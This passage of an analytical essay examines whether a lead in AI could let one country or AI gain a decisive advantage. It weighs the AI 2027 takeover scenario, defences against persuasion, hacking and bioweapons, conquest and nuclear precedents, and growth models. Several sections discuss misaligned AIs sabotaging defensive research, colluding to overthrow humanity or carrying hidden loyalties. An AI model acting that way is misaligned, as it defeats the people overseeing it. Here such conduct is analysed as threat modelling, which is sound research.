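The filters and lamps are for defending against biological attack. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, though he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles. One person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a tenfold cut would not be enough, though an 18-fold cut just about would. The multiplication also assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment and that the measures don't overlap. Buterin accepts that a biological war would still be terrible, but he argues that the likelihood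 of partial failure would discourage an AI that already had a strong position to lose.

Buterin is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most specialists, as he acknowledges. He argues that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many bugs at first, but once such tools are widely available, developers can run them before releasing software, leaving attackers little to exploit. His evidence includes a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which deserves limited weight because he took it from an AI-generated survey. Surprisingly, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* supports his view. The two countries' hackers are in deadlock when their AIs are level. Once the American AI has pulled ahead, its attacks slow Chinese AI progress by 40%, which is a serious handicap but comes nowhere near stopping it.

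Buterin wants people to defend themselves against persuasion with their own AI, which would check what other AIs tell them. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person with a slightly less superintelligent adviser. He thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions. Yudkowsky replied by asking where the AI is that talks people out of the delusions chatbots have encouraged, and why nobody built it beforehand. Defences that are technically possible often arrive late. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins people over by giving them excellent advice and by doing ordinary lobbying and office politics extremely well, so the scenario doesn't depend on magical persuasion.

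Kokotajlo agreed that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that a friendly AI belonging to a rival company could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack in time. But he doubted that such a rival would exist. He thought the leading companies would have bought, merged with or crushed most of their competitors by then, and that DeepCent's AI would be as untrustworthy as OpenBrain's. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who could build the trustworthy advisers before the leading AI could undermine them.

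Kokotajlo's other objection was that a country could survive an attack and still lose the war. Even with a power grid that nobody could hack, France would have to defeat the robot armies that Consensus-1 had built with the industry of both the United States and China.

### Three months or six

The discussion also produced some of the few explicit estimates of how far a defender's AI can lag behind an attacker's without losing. Kokotajlo thought six months was probably too long, because the hostile AI might think of a strategy the friendly AIs had missed or find a way to sabotage their defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during an intelligence explosion. Davidson replied that both a takeover and the defences against it require physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month delay "seems fine".

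Neither of them calculated these figures, which are quick judgements in a comment thread. But other numbers in *AI 2027* may explain why two informed people could disagree so much about the same six months. At Agent-4's pace, AI software advances by about a year of ordinary progress every week, so a follower six months behind is missing about 26 years of progress, and one three months behind is missing about 13. The robot economy grows much more slowly, doubling in about a year or a little less. A country that began the same build-up six months late, from the same base, would have roughly 70% as many robots as the leader.

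Kokotajlo's fear applies to an attack that depends mostly on cleverness, while Davidson's reassurance applies to one that depends mostly on factories. The leader's robots would be better designed as well as more numerous, so the 70% figure overstates the follower's position, although a defender doesn't need to match the attacker's robot force.

Kokotajlo added that at least one of the close competitors must have a trustworthy AI. This makes his three months harder to achieve, because he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months. A human controller faces the same delay. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its whole two-month lead by making its AI safe to rely on, and regains it only by taking over other companies' computers. A leader who skips that work to keep the lead may lose control of the AI.

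### Whose side the other AIs would take

In the race ending, DeepCent stays within three months of the frontier, as close as Kokotajlo would like friendly competitors to be, but this doesn't help China. Several replies to Buterin concern this problem. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the defensive technologies Buterin lists would come from AI. If the best AIs are all in one coalition, they could fail to produce whichever defence would stop them, or produce a bad version of it. Demski thinks having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

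Davidson thought people might catch such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for a separate list, and become suspicious if the AI had missed an obviously good idea. Kokotajlo answered that the results would be too ambiguous to get anyone to act, since companies already neglect many worthwhile projects without anyone concluding that the companies are evil.

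Finnveden made the most direct argument about collusion, which is that several misaligned superintelligences, with no loyal one among them, would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Yudkowsky had argued something similar earlier. The blog Bayesian Investor reports his concern that AGIs with different goals would cooperate well enough to behave like a single AGI. It adds that they might limit one another's power while ruling humans without any such limits.

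Davidson asked why such AIs would ally with each other rather than with people, since one defector could expose the rest. Humans also have courts and contracts to make their promises believable, whereas an AI plotting a coup is already breaking its promises. Another commenter argued that an AI that split the universe with two others would get a third of it, while humanity might offer 80% for help in defeating them. Finnveden agreed that people should try to make such offers but put the chance that they would offer enough below 50%, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. A further reply was that humans couldn't enforce or even verify a bargain with a superintelligence.

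All of this matters less if no small group of AIs comes to dominate. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks a balance among many competing AIs is more likely than one AI dominating, partly because the gaps between competitors are narrow and extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Such a balance would help people only if some of the AIs were on their side.

### If the rival's AI is loyal

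Rival states would meet this last condition if AI obeys its controller, because their AIs would serve governments with opposed interests. An obedient Chinese AI would have no reason to hold back a defence against the United States, or to bargain with American AI without its government's knowledge. Demski's coalition and Finnveden's conspiracy therefore do not carry over to a human controller. The two governments might make a deal of their own, but that would not mean one had conquered the other.

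Buterin's conditions for a successful defence are also easier for a great power to satisfy. Two of them are that the attacker's puppets do not run everybody's police and armed forces, and that the attacker does not control public debate so completely that nobody prepares. China would meet both from the start in a contest with the United States. Kokotajlo's point about France is somewhat weaker too, since a human controller would have the industry of one superpower, not two. His prediction that the leader would absorb its competitors is plausible for American companies, which the US government can compel to merge, but not for DeepCent.

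Smaller countries could be vulnerable to whoever supplies their AI. In the AI Futures Project sequel, the United States sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for governments that accept its inspectors, and lets them use its best model. A country that ran its army and ministries on that model would be almost as exposed to the United States as the humans in *AI 2027* are to Agent-5. Stolen AI carries a similar risk, because the thief can't be sure what instructions the original owner hid in it.

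Kokotajlo's worry that a stronger AI could find an attack nobody else has thought of applies whoever that AI obeys. A loyal Chinese AI could still overlook a weakness that an American one six months ahead had found. Davidson's answer also still applies, because a government needs time to build robots and missiles, just as a rogue AI does. A controller in a hurry would therefore have to rely on methods that need little new hardware, such as hacking and persuasion. In the slowdown ending, these achieve surprisingly little against a government with its own AI. American hacking slows China down but doesn't stop it. The American superintelligence also correctly suspects that DeepCent-2 is disloyal. US diplomats offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse.

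## Historical leads: conquest, industry and the atomic bomb

When writers on AI discuss large technological leads that states have held, they most often cite the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, Britain's head start in industry, and the four years in which only the United States had atomic bombs. These states won lasting dominance mainly over people who had no comparable technology. They gained wealth and influence when competing with rivals who had similar technology, but did not rule them.

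### Conquest by a few hundred men

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that a small force with only a moderate advantage can quickly conquer a large part of the world. The essay has three examples:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By 1521 he had captured the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
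- Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He seized the emperor at a meeting to which he had promised to come in peace, and then ruled through him and later puppets.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

The Aztecs and Incas had no steel armour, horses or gunpowder, so they are the closest these cases come to unprepared defenders. But Kokotajlo doesn't think the Spaniards' technology was overwhelming. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He also doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy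 and diplomacy, because they had practised. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. An AI might therefore be able to take over with weapons and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents', without godlike technology.

Historians give much more weight to the Spaniards' allies. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall says native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. An article from Oxford University Press (2021) calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a "blatant falsehood", since tens of thousands of Mesoamericans served as guides, fighters and translators. The conquistadors wrote many of the early accounts and had a motive to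 exaggerate their own part.

Disease helped too. Matthew Barnett, replying beneath the AI Impacts essay, argued that disease explained the American conquests better than technology or strategy did. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro, killed their emperor and his successor, and led to a civil war over the throne. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who won without help from a plague or a civil war. Restall attributes the fall of the Aztecs to a combination of causes, which ICT, a Native American news outlet, lists as contagious disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel.

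The importance of allies supports part of Kokotajlo's argument. In the talk, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process: each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the attacker never has to be stronger than everyone at once. A country that led in AI could also recruit allies by offering them its models, but a near-peer rival could make competing offers. Spain's allies also make it harder to tell how much the Spanish lead contributed to the conquest, because most of the soldiers on the winning side had local weapons.

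Afonso's opponents were the closest to near-peer rivals. In several battles they had more cannons and gunpowder than he did, although Portuguese ships, armour and cannons were probably somewhat better. He won a great deal, but he was trying to control ports and trade rather than conquer whole empires, and the great land powers of Asia survived him. Spain and Portugal also did not conquer France or England, which had steel, horses and gunpowder of their own.

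The Spanish lead also lasted much longer than people expect a lead in AI to last. The Inca ruler Manco Inca rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. The Incas could not build a steel and gunpowder industry in that time, but a rival six months behind in AI could build nearly everything the leader had at the start.

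Kokotajlo denies that he picked these cases to fit his argument. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a third example from the same period, and then found Afonso. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he hasn't left out a long list of failures against comparable targets. When someone at the talk asked about failed expeditions, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved or met a similar end. His estimate was a rough one from memory, but it suggests that many expeditions with the same technology conquered nothing.

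### Britain and the slow spread of industry

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and economic models of AI later used its growing share of world output as an input. Britain tried to keep its lead by banning the export of key technology. Kokotajlo notes that the bans failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He argues that an AI project could keep its secrets better, since it has far fewer people and places to guard than a whole economy.

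Industry helped Europeans dominate much of the world, but it did not let any one European power dominate the others. Kokotajlo thinks that any great power of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. If he is right, weapons that were not decisive among near-peers would have been decisive against unprepared defenders.

Part of the reason may be that broad technologies take a long time to affect military power. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving, have many uses across the economy, and depend on other inventions to reach their full value. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines in the eighteenth century and became a general source of power for factories, railways and warships only in the nineteenth.

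Ding and Dafoe find the same delay in military uses of electricity. The first practical industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity had its full effect on manufacturing only in the 1920s. Scientists demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet got its first wireless telegraphs in 1900 but had only a patchy global network in 1914, and Germany did not equip its whole air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Submarines, which have far fewer uses, spread faster. The first modern one entered service around 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913.

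Much of electricity's military value came through factories. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Contemporaries mostly expected something more dramatic, and in 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 armies would fight with waves of electricity that destroyed everything for hundreds of miles. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor who did more than almost anyone to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Forecasts of which weapon will turn an AI lead into victory deserve similar caution.

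Slow adoption gives followers time to respond, but it doesn't guarantee that they will catch up. The political scientists Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz have argued that general-purpose technologies may spread quickly and narrow military gaps. Ding and Dafoe disagree, because a country needs engineers, factories and trained users to benefit from these technologies. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in battle, yet Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. It could master one application of electricity without being able to electrify its whole military. Britain and Russia fought on the same side in the First World War, so this comparison can't show how much a twenty-year lead in electricity would have helped Britain in a war between them.

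On this view, a rival that steals the leader's AI model has something like a first dynamo. It still needs data centres, skilled staff and armed forces that can use the model. Meeting those needs would be hard for a poor country but much easier for China, which already has a huge industrial base. Ding (2024) develops the economic side of the argument in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*. To explain why some countries gain most from technological revolutions, Ding emphasises how widely they adopt the new technology, whereas the usual explanation emphasises their ability to monopolise innovation in new industries.

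These delays might be shorter for AI, because advanced AI could do much of the work that electricity left to people, such as designing new factory layouts and teaching sailors to use radios. Some delays would remain, since somebody would still have to pour concrete, build machines and persuade the captains. Ding and Dafoe also rely mainly on one detailed case, so the length of the delay for electricity is a poor forecast for AI, but it is a reason not to assume that AI's delay will be close to zero.

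### The four-year atomic monopoly

The atomic bomb gives the clearest dates. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. Until then the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, but it had a vast army, an air force and its own bomb project.

The American lead was much smaller in practice than the word "monopoly" suggests. The table compares figures from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of historical statistics, with figures from 1993 by the US Department of Energy (DOE). A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

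| Year | Warheads, Gartner | Warheads, DOE | Total megatons, DOE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 369 | 299 | 9.53 |

The DOE figures probably deserve more weight because they are the government's own. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) notes that the energy secretary released the official totals for 1946 to 1961 only in 1993. On either count, the United States had few bombs for most of the monopoly. In September 1945, air force planners wanted at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. By the official count, the stockpile passed 123 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and 466 in 1952.

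The early bombs were also hard to make and use. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first mass-produced bomb went into production in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes the bombs of the late 1940s as more than ten feet long and over five tons in weight. The military normally stored them in pieces, and a trained crew needed almost a day to assemble one. Slow, propeller-driven bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters, which by the late 1940s included jets.

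The American conversion time was about as long as the Soviet lag. The Americans had a bomb in 1945, but they did not have an arsenal large enough for their war plans until the Soviet Union was about to test its first weapon.

Even a successful attack might not have brought victory. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42. Losing a few more cities might have provoked Stalin into overrunning the rest of Europe. The thirteen bombs of 1947 had a combined force of about 260,000 tons of TNT, which could have killed a terrible number of people but probably wouldn't have disarmed a country that size.

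The American lead in numbers lasted long after the monopoly ended. A table republished by the Indian campaign group CNDP, *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, lists 369 American warheads and 5 Soviet ones in 1950, and 1,005 and 50 in 1952. But a much larger arsenal is not necessarily a usable advantage. The 74-fold lead of 1950 did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, which could still threaten to destroy some American or allied cities and whose army could threaten Western Europe.

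### Whether a longer monopoly would have been enough

Bostrom, by contrast, suggests in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on decisive strategic advantage that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage during its nuclear monopoly, or been able to gain one. It could have made an all-out effort to build bombs, then attacked, or threatened to attack, the industry behind any rival programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

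Another participant in the reading group thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and then quickly replacing the bombs it used. Actual production makes this doubtful, since the United States built only seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947. But those were peacetime figures, and a government set on conquest would have tried to build more.

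A longer American lead would more likely have been decisive. If the Soviets had first tested a bomb in 1953, four years later than they did, the Americans would by then have had more than a thousand warheads and would already have tested a hydrogen bomb. They would also have had time to build better bombers. They could quite plausibly have destroyed Soviet industry and kept the Soviets from producing a bomb. The American failure to dominate after 1945 therefore doesn't rule out that a longer monopoly could have been decisive.

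Whether a country is willing to use its lead also matters. Bostrom thinks conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable harm, even during the American nuclear monopoly. But the harm shrinks as the leading country's superiority grows. If a country could disarm every rival at the press of a button, without killing anyone, its leaders would be much more tempted to do so.

The United States tried to use its nuclear monopoly as a bargaining chip. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. The Americans could not make him accept the plan, even though it was a much milder outcome than conquest.

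An AI lead could be easier to exploit than the early lead in atomic bombs in one respect. Developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their computers allow, whereas each early bomb took a great deal of scarce material and labour. This would matter most for a purely digital attack, which needs no new factories.

### From a lead of thirty years to one of months

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one state could have taken over the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. From this he estimated that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive.

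Kokotajlo supports the claim with an analogy to Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. He also points out that by 1860 a single iron-hulled steamship could have beaten the best fleets of 1850 combined.

Kokotajlo gave two reasons why an AI project might keep such a lead. Leaks and spying depend largely on people and institutions, so they might not speed up nearly as much as research does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. AI companies can also go years without a profit, so they might not have to sell their best technology. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of gradual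 but fast transition.

However, his illustration contains an arithmetic error. He imagines a project whose lead narrows to six months, and says this would be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for a six-month lead to equal 30 years.

Kokotajlo later found a more important mistake himself, the one behind his comparison with two cars in a strong wind. He had overlooked that shared progress shortens a lead measured in time. He concludes in his review that when most progress comes from public discoveries, keeping a three-year lead throughout the speed-up is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century, which no great power managed. The mistake concerns how a project would get and keep the lead,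 and Kokotajlo still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if somebody had it.

That remaining claim depends on the historical comparison. One commenter objected that Germany in 1939 relied on trade and supplies that did not exist in 1910. Its tanks might have beaten every army they met until they ran out of fuel, and the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel or suitable steel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and reorganised its economy within a year or two, but after further argument he conceded that the commenter might be right. A country that leads in AI could have the same weakness if it relied on foreign chips, minerals or machinery.

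The thought experiment also gives the world of 1910 no warning. If a real country had pulled 30 years ahead, its rivals would have seen its early tanks and aircraft long before it had the full lead, and they could have copied some of them, formed alliances or attacked. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, describes this game of "catch-up" as central to military affairs for millennia.

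These examples also suffer from selection bias, because iron warships and colonial conquests are remembered for how much the technology mattered. The same commenter offered Afghanistan as a counterexample. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of its opponents' serious weapons dated from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the United States still failed politically. A single case can prove that a small force is able to conquer an empire, but estimating how often a 30-year lead brings dominance would require a list of all such leads, including those that didn't bring it, and nobody in this debate has compiled one.

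### Usual lags and the length of a takeoff

Bostrom makes less use of conquest and more of ordinary technology races. He asks whether one AI project could finish its "takeoff", the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, before the next project begins. To judge this, he compares the length of a takeoff with the lags between the United States and the Soviet Union in six races:

| Technology | Leader | Approximate lag |
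|---|---|---:|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the typical lag between projects is longer than the takeoff, so the first project almost certainly finishes alone. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably undergo it at the same time, and perhaps none will ever get far enough ahead to dominate. Bostrom thinks a takeoff of intermediate length could have either outcome.

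The lags before others catch up have generally become shorter over the centuries. China kept a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years. But ideas can still stay secret for a while. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of modern encryption several years before academics independently discovered them in 1976 and 1978. This may be a closer parallel to AI than the atomic bomb is, because nobody needed a new factory to use the ideas.

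The length of a lag also depends on what counts as catching up. The one-month figure for human spaceflight compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit with Alan Shepard's much simpler flight, which did not reach orbit. The Americans needed another nine months to put a person into orbit. A follower's AI could likewise match the leader's on a famous test long before it was as useful in a war.

In Bostrom's most interesting example, the leading project is six months ahead and a takeoff lasts one year. A project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a "crossover point", after which the AI drives most of its own improvement, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The two takeoffs overlap, but when the leader finishes in month 12, the follower is still improving slowly and won't reach its crossover point until month 15.

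Bostrom says this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to disable the competing projects. But the follower would have its own superintelligence by month 18, so the leader would have six months to stop it. That might be long enough to wreck the follower's data centres by hacking, if the follower could not restore them from backups or retaliate, but it would be much too short to build a new air force by any known method. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader's success. Bostrom notes that spying, public information and proof that something works generally help projects that are behind, and all three helped the country that was behind in the atomic race.

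## Economic models of how a lead grows or fades

A head start in AI would matter much more if it also produced a much larger economy, because a larger economy can pay for more chips, robots and weapons. The history of technology suggests that followers usually copy the leader and narrow the gap. Two researchers have recently modelled whether AI could change this pattern. Tom Davidson published one model in August 2025 at the research organisation Forethought, and the economist Tobias Sytsma published the other in February 2026 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In both models, a lead can grow until rivals cannot compete, but only if it grows faster than followers can copy it.

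### Why fast growth alone changes nothing

Economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes. If one country produces 60 units and another produces 40, and both double their output, they produce 120 and 80. The larger country still has 60% of the total, whether the doubling took thirty years or one. AI that made every country grow ten times faster would therefore leave their relative sizes unchanged.

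In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a world in which larger economies grow faster. At present a country can't quickly turn its output into more workers. After AGI it could spend its output on chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. Davidson represents growth of this kind with the equation

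Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t).

Here Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly output raises the growth rate. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. When t reaches 1/(kY0), the equation gives infinite output. No real economy can do that, so the equation can only describe the period before other limits slow growth.

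Suppose two countries start at 60 and 40, and k is set so that the larger grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%. The larger country would reach its limit after about 33 years.

| | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Year 30 (90% of the way to the limit) | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Year 33 (99% of the way) | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

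The smaller country nearly triples its output but still becomes almost irrelevant. Most of the change comes in the last three years, when the doubling time of the larger country's output falls from about two years to about three months.

Here too, a fixed time lag becomes a larger gap as growth speeds up. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. Once output doubles every two years, the same lag makes the larger economy 128 times the size of the other. This lag comes from the difference in economic size, and a lead in AI could be far shorter.

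Economists disagree about whether growth would accelerate like this, and Davidson acknowledges that most do not expect AGI to speed it up significantly. Trammell and Korinek reviewed research on automating essentially all work and concluded that machines able to make more machines would raise growth dramatically. They think automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when growth would keep accelerating. New ideas become harder to find, so two kinds of feedback have to outweigh that difficulty: progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces runaway growth within six years.

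### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson then raises four objections to his own argument. One is that trade makes countries grow more like a single economy. If the countries of 60 and 40 traded freely, the growth of both would depend on their combined size, and their shares could stay the same. On this view, growth increases with the size of the trading bloc rather than the size of the country.

A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. With that share, it could refuse to trade, or accept only deals that let it keep increasing its lead. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If every country got the same AI at once and the United States stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

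Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly pass that mark. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US about 73% of the total. The same increase would take China from about 20% to two-thirds. The comparison with Britain is weak evidence, because the period begins more than two centuries before Britain industrialised and ends with Britain still below a tenth of world output. Unlike a small country, one that starts at 25% can't multiply its share without needing most of the world's workers, land and materials.

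An alliance could reach a majority of world output without any such growth. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left.

The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if America were cut off from trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson answers that the rest of the world would suffer too. If both sides lost two-thirds of their output, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%. Once its output was doubling every year, or even every week, the leader would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

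This answer works only if both sides lose about equally. Suppose the leader's output falls from 60 to 20, while the others, who still have ASML and the Taiwanese chip factories, fall only from 40 to 30. The leader now has 40% of the total, and the rest of the world is on course to outgrow it.

### Copying and precedent

Davidson finds the objection about diffusion the most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods because they could adopt technology that others had already invented. AI developers copy each other in a similar way. Davidson says OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made such systems much easier to reproduce, partly because it included a graph of how performance improved with more computing power. Followers can also train models on the leader's outputs and take apart any robot they can buy.

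He also expects leading companies to spread their technology themselves. An AI leader would have abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers would be abroad. An American AI company could earn a great deal by teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. A single American company might keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the German manufacturers might keep it instead.

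The American government could ban these sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. The ban would also block deals that both parties wanted. An American company selling to a German one cares about the price and has little reason to care that Germany as a whole learns how the technology works. Davidson therefore thinks stopping diffusion would take a large, coordinated government effort. A group that had seized power might make that effort, as might an alliance that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

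The last objection is that forming one bloc sets a precedent for forming a smaller one within it. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson suggests that members might accept the risk, use AI to make binding promises, or share an ideology that holds them together. He adds that if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of it from breaking away. He finds the answers about ideology and government the most compelling.

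He tentatively concludes that the leading country, the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. He is unsure whether it would. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries. In that case no single government would dominate the world economy, because the United States would depend on its allies to keep the bloc's majority.

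A country that had outgrown the others might still lose its lead. Davidson expects growth to slow as technology approaches its limits, which would let the others catch up. The leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Space offers far more energy than the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 90% of world output would keep about 90% permanently. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% could take nearly everything.

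### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Kokotajlo, commenting on the essay, thought a leader would need much less effort to stay ahead. As in 2019, he argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. He added that reverse engineering would also happen at human speed, so whatever rivals copied would soon be obsolete, and that an automated AI project would have few human employees for spies to recruit. He concluded that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. He thought a lead of years would definitely be enough and a lead of months might be. One of his examples was Israel with a six-month lead.

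Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and asked why AI should speed up invention more than it speeds up copying. Kokotajlo had been imagining followers who were mostly humans without superintelligence, which is close to the case of unprepared defenders, while Davidson had been imagining followers who had slightly older AI or could buy the leader's. After working through the numbers for an explosion as steep as the one in *AI 2027*, Davidson accepted that a six-month lag could plausibly leave Germany unable to catch up by using Chinese AI.

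*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower in a way that helps show why the speed of copying matters so much. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, which closes a fixed percentage of the remaining gap each month. Suppose the leader stops advancing when it is 100 points ahead, copying closes 13% of the gap a month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower then takes about twelve months to catch up. It would take about six if it kept gaining 16.4 points a month, as it does at first, but copying adds less as the gap shrinks.

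If the leader keeps moving at 16.4 points a month, the gap stays at 100. Two things could happen if the leader doubles its speed and the follower's own research stays the same:

- If copying still closes 13% of the gap a month, the gap grows to about 226 points and the time lag rises from six months to about seven.
- If copying also becomes twice as fast, the gap grows to only about 113 points and the lag falls to about three and a half months.

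The first case is closer to what Kokotajlo expects, and the second to what Davidson expects. In both cases, the gap eventually stops growing unless the leader keeps speeding up.

Gan also assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. From this Gan infers, rather than measures, that copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Halving the rate of diffusion in the model raises the catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9, because the follower's own research continues, which suggests that secrecy has limits.

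To last, a head start in AI also has to become a head start in factories and robots. Like Ord, Davidson expects improvements in AI software to level off eventually, which would let followers catch up in AI. If the leader didn't have most of the world's useful machinery by then, the others could still outgrow it. Kokotajlo expects industrial growth to overlap with the intelligence explosion and to be fast enough for the leader to own most of that machinery before the others catch up.

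A simple calculation shows how fast it would have to be. If the leader grows alone for six months while the rest of the world stands still, the number of doublings it needs to reach half of world output is

log2(rest of the world's output / leader's output).

| Leader's starting share of world output | Doublings needed | Time per doubling with a six-month lead |
|---:|---:|---:|
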